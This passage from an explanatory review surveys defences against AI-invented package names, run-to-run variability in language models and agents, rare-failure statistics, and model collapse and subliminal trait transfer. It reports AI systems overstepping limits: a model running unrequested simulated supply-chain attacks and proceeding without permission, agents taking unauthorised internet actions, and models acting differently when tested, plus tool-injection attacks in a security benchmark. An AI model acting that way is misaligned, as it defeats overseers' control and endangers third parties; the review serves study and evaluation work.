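A company can apply some controls whichever model its developers use. The strictest is to allow installation only from a list of reviewed packages. This blocks invented names and squatted ones, and it would also block tabula unless a reviewer had approved it. Reviewing each new package takes time, and a hurried reviewer could make the same mistake as the model.

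A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint of each package's contents. It prevents later installations from silently fetching something different. It does not protect a developer who adds the wrong package in the first place, because the lockfile then records that package.

Some tools can refuse packages or versions below a minimum age, which gives registries and security companies time to find malicious code. An age limit would stop an attacker who registers a name and expects victims the same day, but not one who registers it early and waits. tabula would also pass easily. Hillah and colleagues used recent registration only as a warning sign, so their experiment does not show how many attacks an age limit would prevent.

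Registries can also reserve names. Spira and colleagues propose finding the names that models are likely to invent and registering them in advance, so that those names redirect to the real project. A short list could help considerably, since the few names that all five models invented in Churilov's experiment accounted for a large share of the mentions. But new models and new projects will produce new names, and many invented names have no obvious real package to redirect to.

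Park also recommends installing packages suggested by AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access that the system deletes after each run. A sandbox can stop a bad package from reaching passwords and other files, but it does not prevent the package from being installed. The protection ends if the developer copies the project, with the bad package still in it, to a normal computer.

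Many of these controls depend on people paying attention, but none of the experiments measured how often developers check a suggested package before installing it. Raj and Sahu asked 24 computer science students to try their detector. The students rated it 4.4 out of 5 on average, which shows that they liked the tool but doesn't measure how they behave without it. An earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Hillah and colleagues cite, gives some reason for concern. Among its 47 participants, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed their code was more secure.

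| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the package exists | Names that nobody has registered | Squatted names and unrelated packages |
| Checking the registry record | Some new or poorly documented packages | Attackers who fill in the record or wait |
| Retrieval or self-checking | Some invented names | Many others, especially when the prompt contains a fake name |
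| Fine-tuning | Most invented names in the 2024 tests | The remainder, and a large loss of coding ability |
| PackMonitor | All unlisted names in the commands it monitors | Squatted or unrelated packages on the list, and names in other files |
| Adaptive unlearning | About 88% of invented names in tests | The remainder, and names that attackers register before training |
| Compulsory search | Many wrong names, including those of new projects | Misleading search results and false requests |
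| Approved-package list | Packages that nobody has reviewed | Reviewers' mistakes and later attacks on approved packages |
| Lockfile | Unnoticed changes to packages already in a project | A wrong package when someone first adds it |
| Minimum package age | Recently registered squats | Older squats and old unrelated packages |
| Reserved names | Squatting on the reserved names | Every other invented name |
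| Sandbox | Damage outside the sandbox during installation | Bad packages that stay in the project |

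## Experiments on how much a system varies from run to run

A test usually records one answer to each prompt, but the next person to send the same prompt may get a different one. Most of the differences come from random sampling, rounding that changes with a server's load, small changes in wording, and updates to the model. Agents also vary because the websites and tools they use do not always respond in the same way.

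### Random choice of tokens

At any temperature above zero, the software picks tokens partly at random. Once two runs differ, they tend to stay different, because each token affects the next. If two runs have a 99% chance of picking the same token at each step, the chance that they still match after 100 tokens is 37% (0.99^100). In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, at a temperature of 0.7 and got a new answer nearly every time.

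Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so reusing the seed reproduces the same numbers. At a temperature of zero, the software needs no random numbers. Both measures control this kind of variation, but on an ordinary server neither guarantees identical answers, because the token probabilities themselves can change between runs.

### Rounding that depends on other users

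Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, each result rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large language model does billions of additions for each token.

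*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes varying answers to batching. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses a fast way of dividing up the sums for each batch size. It may split one long sum among several processors when the batch is small, but give each sum to a single processor when the batch is large. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. A user's answer can thus depend on how busy the server is, although other users' text does not leak into it. The company also multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one graphics chip and got an identical result every time. This counts against the common explanation that answers vary because the chip's many processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

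To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but from that point on the model was continuing two different texts. The test shows that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output, but the figure of 80 is not typical of all requests because it comes from one prompt with a long answer.

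Rounding can change the top token only when two tokens are almost tied. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities directly. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on several types of chip, mixing each test question with 1 to 15 unrelated ones. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The formula that converts scores into probabilities explains most of this pattern. At a temperature of 1, a small change Δ in a token's score changes its probability p by about

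p(1 − p) · Δ

A change of 0.01 in the score moves a probability of 50% by 0.25 percentage points but a probability of 99% by only 0.01 points. Rounding therefore affects a model most where no single next token is much more likely than the others. The same shifts occur at higher temperatures, where random sampling hides them.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The remedy is to make the calculation batch-invariant, which means adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which the order can change:

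1. For normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the model, one processor does the whole sum for each token, even when other processors are idle.
2. For matrix multiplication, the software uses one method for all batch sizes instead of switching to the fastest. This made the operation about 20% slower.
3. For attention, with which the model weighs up the earlier tokens, the software fixes the size of the pieces into which it divides the text. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 or some other number of pieces, depending on the load. The new version always uses pieces of 256, with 232 left over.

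With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. On one chip with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The improved version took about 62% longer than the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for running models on servers. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so answers can be repeatable at temperatures above zero.

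Repeatable arithmetic is also useful in reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another uses them to update the model. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, small numerical differences between the two programs made training fail partway through unless the researchers corrected for them. When the two programs gave exactly the same numbers, training ran smoothly without the correction.

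The guarantee covers one combination of hardware and software. A different chip or a new version of the software may round numbers differently. The same prompt may then produce a different answer, which will be equally repeatable.

### Changes of wording and of model

Differences caused by rewording a prompt matter as much in practice as run-to-run variation, because testers try only a few of the thousands of wordings the public uses. Strictly, they are a separate effect, since a reworded prompt is a new input. When Nicholson replaced some words with synonyms at a temperature of zero, the ratio of distinct answers to runs rose from 0.24 to 0.57 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for Llama. Each prompt had 20 or 30 runs, so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored 0.03 to 0.05.

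This is weak evidence. Nicholson worked alone, tested two small models, described the Llama model inconsistently and counted any difference in words as a new answer. The Llama model also handled one request at a time, so batching should not have caused variation, and Nicholson does not explain why its answers to identical prompts still varied. Spira and colleagues' tests are better evidence that wording matters, since small changes to a request strongly affected how often the coding agents searched the web.

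Model updates cause a different problem. A provider can change the model behind a familiar name, or switch to a cheaper version that stores its numbers with fewer digits, without telling users. Running more tests reduces the uncertainty from sampling and rounding, but tests from before an update describe a model that is no longer in use. Users can look for such changes by regularly sending the same prompts and comparing the answers, as Fu and colleagues mention, but they first need to know how much the answers normally vary. For rare failures, this takes a lot of runs. Telling a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% reliably takes about 2,300 runs before the change and as many after it. (This assumes the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the change.)

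### Agents that solve a task only sometimes

Agents can magnify small differences, because one different command leads to different results and then to different decisions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings ten times on each problem, which gave 60,000 runs.

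Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Published improvements of two or three points based on a single run could therefore be luck. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. It also lowered the average score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds, but barely changed that of Devstral-2.

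An average score doesn't show how often an agent succeeds on the same problem. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore also calculated how many problems an agent would solve at least once in five attempts, and how many it would solve in all five.

| Agent | At least once in five | Average single attempt | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |

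DeepSWE-preview nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others. If it instead had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together. Security failures are probably uneven in the same way, so some inputs may trigger a failure almost every time, while most never do.

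These were coding tasks, not attacks, but both outer columns also matter for security. A defender needs an agent to behave safely every time, while an attacker can try repeatedly and may need only one success. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends that security tests report the worst result and the frequency of serious failures as well as the average.

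### A stable rate of unsafe code

Overall rates can stay steady even when individual results vary. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues had three open-weight models write C++ programs for 851 competitive-programming tasks. Each model wrote three programs per task at a temperature of 1. The researchers then ran the programs with sanitizers, tools that report errors such as writing outside a variable's allotted memory. Attackers can sometimes exploit such errors.

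| Model | Share of programs with a detected error, lowest and highest of three sets |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.2% to 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% to 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 9.5% to 10.0% |

Each set contained roughly 700 programs that compiled, so chance alone could easily produce differences of a percentage point or two. The models averaged 9.3%, compared with 2.6% for programs people had written for the same tasks. The models' rates were steady across sets, so this gap is not the result of one unlucky set.

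Mahmud and colleagues do not report how often the three programs for each task agreed. A steady 9% error rate could mean that the models make errors on the same 9% of tasks every time, or that every task carries a 9% risk. In the second case, a developer who checks one program learns little about the next. The averages also simplify the comparison with human code. Among programs that passed all their tests, errors were less common in the models' code (1.8%) than in the human code (3.6%), although few of the models' programs passed. A different checking tool, which analyses possible inputs without running the program, found slightly fewer faults in the models' code than in the human code. Its results also varied more, by up to 7.6 points between sets from the same model.

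### Test results that depend on irrelevant details

A security test can give the same result every time and still depend on a detail unrelated to security. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, call such details content-free state. Their main example comes from Agent Security Bench, a test that gives an agent two harmless tools and one that belongs to an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool.

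The order in which the agent sees the tools depends on Python's hash seed, a number that Python normally chooses at random each time it starts. Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight agents on 400 test cases at a temperature of zero, using a server that handled one request at a time. With the same hash seed, every result was identical. With a different seed, up to 17% of an agent's results changed. The overall attack success rate moved by no more than 5 points, because new successes offset new failures. In 20,770 comparisons of one case under two seeds, the results never differed when the tools were in the same order.

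Fixing the order would make the results repeatable, but the order chosen would still affect them. Only the attackers' tools in this benchmark have names that begin with a capital letter, so ordinary sorting puts the attacker's tool first. For Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of the 400 attacks (48%) succeeded with sorted tools and 118 (30%) with the reverse order. The average over 12 sets of random orders was 38%.

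These shifts can be larger than the effect of a defence. One defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. To find out how much of this the seed could explain, Bounite and Iklassov used a simple limit:

|D − D′| ≤ I_A + I_B

D and D′ are the defence's measured effects with two different seeds. I_A is the share of results that change with the seed when the defence is on, and I_B is the share that change when it is off. Here 44 results changed with the defence and 59 without it, so the limit is (44 + 59)/400, or 25.8 points. In the worst case, the seed could therefore account for the whole effect. The researchers then tested the agent with and without the defence on the same eight new sets of random tool orders. The defence lowered the success rate every time, by 4.8 points on average,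 which suggests a small but real effect.

The order of information also affects models that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven such models 98 proposed actions, each with the same evidence in several orders. Six of the models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the most stable, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Some decisions switched between allowing an action and blocking it.

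Commercial services gave different results even when nothing in the test changed. When the researchers repeated identical runs of Agent Security Bench, 13.8% of the results changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. On a smaller test of 35 cases from another benchmark, neither model's results changed, so the amount of variation depends on the task as well as the service.

Some agents appeared to resist attacks when they had only failed to act. In four runs, the server rejected every request because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark recorded that no attacks had succeeded. One defence worked largely by making an agent inactive. Of the attacks it stopped on Mistral-Nemo-12B, 69% ended without the agent using any tool.

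### The arithmetic of rare failures

If an agent fails in a share p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

| True failure rate | No failure in 5 runs | In 50 runs | In 300 runs | In 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 4.9% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 74% | 0.005% |

A tester who sees no failure in 300 runs cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20. In general, n runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the rate p. It takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 3 million to show that it is below one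 in a million.

An agent can easily run more times after release than it did in testing. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing a 300-run test. Over 10,000 runs, it will fail about ten times on average, and the chance that it never fails is about 1 in 20,000.

A good test also needs both repeated prompts and new ones. Repeating a prompt measures run-to-run variation, while trying new prompts is more likely to uncover inputs that always cause trouble. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the others. A tester who tries 300 randomly chosen prompts once each has a 95% chance of finding a failure, compared with 1% for a tester who tries one randomly chosen prompt 300 times.

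### Forecasting failures from a small sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. The method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt makes the model show a particular behaviour. An ordinary test cannot distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from zero. But if the behaviour is giving one specific answer, researchers can calculate the chance by multiplying the probabilities of that answer's tokens, even if the model never produces the answer during the test.

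The method works as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour and a random sample of prompts like those that users will send.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each prompt.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
4. Take the prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line that relates ψ to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above it.
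5. Extend the line to estimate the highest score that is likely among a much larger number of prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has −ln p = 12 and the riskiest of 1,000 has −ln p = 9, each tenfold increase multiplies −ln p by 0.75.

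| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Its chance of causing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | 2.2% |

In this example, a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss the behaviour, although one of the first million prompts would cause it about once in every 45 attempts. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power.

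The forecast depends on a few extreme prompts, so an error in one of their probabilities can change it a lot. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the sample, so it may miss the danger if one user in 50,000 writes in a way that none of the test prompts represent. It does not apply to attackers who search for prompts that work. Probabilities are harder to estimate for agents, because their behaviour depends on what their tools return. An update to the model makes the forecast out of date. Someone also has to choose the behaviour first, so the method cannot forecast failures that nobody has thought of.

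### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of new models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on software suppliers outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. All the attacks were simulated.

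At a rate of 6.3%, five independent runs would include no attack about 72% of the time. Even at 29.2%, they would include none 18% of the time. The rates themselves are also uncertain unless the number of runs was large. For example, if AISI had tested each model 48 times, 3 attacks would give 6.3% and 14 would give 29.2%, and Sol's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

The results seem to conflict with OpenAI's account of Astra, which describes it as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the same document also describes less favourable tests by outsiders, including some in which Astra asked for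 permission and carried on without receiving it.

Both sets of results could be correct, because a model's failure rate varies with the setting. A model may behave well on everyday coding tasks and badly in a hacking exercise, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The AISI figures also count completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as on how often it tries.

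In an earlier exercise, from 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. The attempts were unsuccessful and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two of the actions, says the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible cause.

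The 10 runs are 8% of the total, but that figure averages over seven models and two ranges and is not the rate for any one model. Each model had only about 17 runs on average, and a model that misbehaved in 6.3% of its runs would have had a 33% chance of showing no misbehavior in 17. Some runs contained more than one of the 19 actions, so the actions are not independent failures.

### The case for and against repeatable systems

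Repeatable output makes it much easier to investigate a failure. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that an unchanged agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. Developers may then be unable to tell whether they have found a real fault or an unlucky run. If they can repeat the run exactly, they can look for the step that went wrong, correct it and check that the correction works. Repeatable output also lets an auditor confirm that a recorded answer came from the model a company claims to have used. Repeating an agent's run also requires a record of what its tools returned, because repeating the model's calculations does not restore a web page that has since changed.

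Repeatability can help attackers, because they can prepare for a package name or web domain that the system invents every time. It can also mislead testers, because a single repeatable run shows only one of the results the system could produce with different seeds, wording or tool order.

A provider can keep some of the benefits of both fixed and varying seeds by using a new, secret seed for each request and recording it. Investigators could then repeat any answer exactly, but outsiders could not predict which answer a particular user would get. An attacker would still soon find common errors, whatever the seed.

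Deliberately varying the input can also expose unreliable decisions. Bounite and Iklassov gave models that approve agents' actions the same evidence in three random orders, and accepted a decision only if all three answers agreed. This reduced contradictory decisions from 3–47% of proposed actions, depending on the model, to 0–2%. However, each decision took three times as many model calls, and the three answers did not all agree on 5–65% of the actions. A person would then have to review those actions, or the system would have to refuse them.

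Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest letting a model work freely but checking its result before anything else depends on it. A coding agent could write a different program each time, as long as each program passes fixed tests and rules before it becomes part of the product. This deals with variation that affects the final result, but the check has to come before any irreversible action, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file.

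## Experiments on repeated training with model output

In theory, model quality keeps falling if each round of model output replaces the older training data, and falls much less if the older data is kept. Experiments with language models mostly support this, but they use small models and harsher training loops than a developer would choose to run.

### The 2024 experiment on Wikipedia text

Besides analysing bell curves, Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the articles, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the loop for nine rounds.

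They measured quality by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text it has not seen. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the *i*th one a probability of p_i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i)

Lower perplexity means that a model predicts the text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/34 would have a perplexity of 34, as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens.

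Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later rounds used no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points but stayed well below its level before fine-tuning. In another run, every round included a random 10% of the original data, and perplexity rose only slightly. That run also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

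The individual outputs were more alarming than the average results. By the ninth round of training without original data, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their theory of accumulating data on language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. They trained a new model from scratch in each round. The first round used TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories of 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated those stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. After each round, the latest model generated a new dataset the same size as TinyStories, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it.

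With replacement, the test error (the logarithm of perplexity) rose for every model. By the eighth round, the largest model was producing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell.

The accumulating models also had more data to train on. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers tested the intermediate case from their regression theory, in which a larger synthetic dataset replaces the old data each round. Quality still fell, though more slowly, as the theory predicts. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 made quality fall faster in the replacement loop.

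Accumulation gave less protection to a model that generated faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Martínez and others in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. That experiment used a different kind of image model and a much smaller dataset.

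The two papers reach opposite headline conclusions because they emphasise different ways of handling data, but their results agree where their designs overlap. Shumailov and colleagues found that performance fell only slightly when some original data was kept, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that it fell a lot when none was. Accumulating synthetic data can still do some harm. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and others in which accumulation left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

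### Restarting the model or carrying it forward

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new model each round, but a developer can also keep training the same one. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuning loops with OPT-125m. One restarted from the original model every round, while the other continued from the previous round's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Both loops ran for 50 rounds on purely synthetic text. In each round, the latest model wrote one continuation for each of 1,000 short passages from software documentation.

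The measure was the variety of the models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. A separate program converted each answer into 384 numbers, chosen so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The answers then form a cloud of points in 384 dimensions, and the measure is the logarithm of a quantity that shrinks as the cloud does:

ln det G = Σ ln λ_j

Here G is a matrix calculated from the points, and λ_j describes how far they extend in the *j*th of 384 perpendicular directions. After a correction for the number of answers, the measure fell by 151 when each round restarted and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. Divided by 384, these are drops of about 0.39 and 4.0 per direction. In a typical direction, λ therefore fell to about 67% of its starting value (e^−0.39) when each round restarted and to about 2% (e^−4.0) when the weights carried over.

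The comparison does not separate the effect of synthetic data from that of longer training. Each round made five passes over its data, so the model that carried its weights forward had made 250 passes by the end, all on very short texts. A third loop that trained as long on the original passages would show how much variety a model loses through repetition alone. Gu and colleagues did not measure accuracy or perplexity, so a fall in their measure means answers became more alike, not that more of them were false.

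Gu and colleagues propose the method as a way for developers to monitor models for collapse using only the models' answers. But a second, more cautious version of the measure fell by 142 in the restarted loop and by only 2 in the loop that lost far more variety. They interpret a gap like this between the two versions as a sign of early collapse. After 50 rounds, however, the collapse was no longer early, and a developer who watched only the cautious version would have missed it.

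### Models that review their own code

Programmers normally test and review code before adding it to a project, which could stop some errors from reaching later training data. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested whether automatic review has this effect, using four open-weight code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, each model wrote programs, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those, starting from its weights at the end of the previous round.

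The rules were:

- **No review:** keep every program.
- **Compile check:** keep programs that Python can compile, which mainly tests their syntax.
- **Quality check:** keep programs that are long enough and not too repetitive.
- **Self-review by perplexity:** keep the quarter of programs that the model itself finds most predictable.
- **Self-review by verdict:** keep the quarter for which the model most strongly prefers the word "good" to "bad".

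Review works by changing the proportion of correct programs in the training data. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct. A reviewer that accepts 90% of the correct programs and 10% of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 50%. A reviewer that accepts both kinds at the same rate leaves the share at 10%, whatever that rate is. Song and colleagues prove more generally that review has no effect when a model scores all its own programs alike.

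The table shows the share of problems solved in HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests. For each model, it gives the better result from the two external checks and the better result from the two self-reviews.

| Model | Before the loop | No review, round 5 | Best external check, round 5 | Best self-review, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
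| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every rule, but the ranking of the rules is far less certain. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and every score in the round-by-round results for SantaCoder, StarCoder2 and Qwen corresponds to a whole number of them. This suggests that each score is based on one program per problem, not the 200 described in the paper. SantaCoder's three final scores would then be 12, 13 and 17 problems solved, and chance could easily produce those differences. On MBPP+, another set of programming tasks, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no review than with the checks selected for this table.

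Song and colleagues conclude that repeated training on model output needs external verification to be stable. Their results are consistent with that view but do not establish it, because no external check they tried made training stable, and self-review gave three of the four models their best final HumanEval+ scores. They also did not test repeated fine-tuning on 5,000 human programs, which might have lowered the scores too, so the size of the damage from synthetic data is uncertain.

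The study measured whether programs were correct and whether they ran, but not whether they were secure, although an appendix includes security in its definition of good code. A feedback loop could therefore make vulnerable code more or less common without changing any reported score.

Song and colleagues report that about 90% of the programs selected by the compile check could run, compared with about 35% by the fifth round without review. These figures include programs that stopped with an import error, which occurs when Python cannot find a component the program needs. In the first round with the compile check, 76% of a sample of 500 programs stopped this way, and only 12% ran without any error. Many of the missing components were probably real packages that the test computer lacked, but an invented package name causes the same error. A program with an invented name would pass a compile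 check and enter the next round's training data, because "import stormlog_reader" is valid syntax.

### Screening text before training

Developers who collect text from the web usually do not know which parts a model wrote. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that scores whole collections of text before training. It uses three signs of model-written text: a narrow vocabulary, a shortage of rare phrases, and unusually similar estimates from three small language models of how predictable each document is. The score is the distance between these measurements and those for text known to be written by humans, adjusted for correlations among the signs.

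The usual argument for screening is that collapse is hard to see, because a model can keep writing fluently after its factual accuracy has begun to decline. Myakala and colleagues cite earlier research for this claim but did not reproduce it in their own test. They fine-tuned a small model on a collection of text that was 70% synthetic and contained eight made-up facts. The model recalled all eight facts with one type of synthetic text and seven with the other. The collection was so small that the model could memorise the facts despite the surrounding text.

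The detector's rate of false alarms was close to its target:

| Setting | Target | Simple threshold | Threshold set on separate clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5% | 0% to 21.1% | 4.4% to 6.7% |
| Strict | 1% | 0% to 21.1% | 0% to 2.2% |

Each range covers six kinds of text, including news, legal contracts and source code, with 90 test documents per kind, so a rate of 4.4% means 4 false alarms. But for every kind except source code, the supposedly human documents came from templates, so the test does not show how often the detector would wrongly flag real contracts or news. The test also replaced the three language models with a simpler statistic.

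Myakala and colleagues do not give a miss rate, the share of synthetic text that would pass unnoticed at these settings. They report that the detector ranked a synthetic document above a clean one 82% to 96% of the time for four small generators, where guessing would give 50%, but each test compared only 12 documents of each kind. All the synthetic text came from templates or a single round of generation, so the experiment does not show whether the detector can recognise output from a repeated loop.

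Computing time is another obstacle. Running the three language models on a billion tokens would take roughly 155 to 294 days on one processor core, and large models train on trillions of tokens. Graphics chips would be much faster, but the team did not test any.

Removing suspicious text can also remove information. When Myakala and colleagues discarded the highest-scoring 75% of their test collection, they lost some of the documents containing the eight facts, and recall fell to six facts in one version and five in the other.

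### Traits that survive filtering

Even a perfect content filter might miss something that training passes on. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the experiment, which worked as follows:

1. The researchers took a base model and gave one copy a preference for owls, either by fine-tuning it or through instructions in the prompt. This copy was the teacher.
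2. The teacher produced data unrelated to owls, such as sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removed any output that was not in the expected format.
4. Another copy of the same base model, the student, trained on what remained.

The student also came to prefer owls. In the main experiment with number sequences, it named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of answers, up from 12% before training. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or chains of reasoning, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

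The dependence on a shared base model suggests an explanation. Giving the teacher a preference for owls changes its weights slightly, which also affects the numbers it produces. If the student has nearly the same weights, learning to imitate those numbers moves its weights in the same direction, towards the preference for owls. In a different model, learning to imitate the same numbers changes the weights differently.

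Xie and Hu warn that a harmful trait could spread in the same way. Filtering by content cannot reliably prevent this, because no individual sequence has to mention the trait. Checking facts would not help either, because the text can be accurate and well written. Developers are most exposed when they train a new version of a model on the output of an older version with the same base, since they control the data and may assume it is clean.

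The student in this experiment trained on a concentrated set of one teacher's output, whereas web text mixes the writing of many people and models. The result therefore does not imply that all model output on the web passes hidden traits to the models trained on it. Subliminal learning differs from model collapse because the student can acquire a trait without getting worse at anything. Xie and Hu point out that nobody has established whether such traits persist over several rounds of training.

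### Which remedies the experiments support

Keeping the original data has the strongest experimental support. It helped with both Wikipedia articles and children's stories, and developers can keep their old collections and add to them without having to identify synthetic text. Text from before chatbots became common is especially useful because its date is good evidence that people wrote it.

A small amount of human data may not be enough, though. Song and colleagues added fresh, verified code to one of their loops, making up about 5% of the training data. After five rounds, the model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% when it trained only on synthetic code that had passed the same check, and 36% with no check. This is evidence against treating 5% or 10% as a safe minimum for every model, but it doesn't show that good data does harm, since these appear to be single runs and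 the loop was severe.

Checking model output before training on it should help when the check tests the quality that matters. For example, automatic tests can reject a program that compiles but gives wrong answers.

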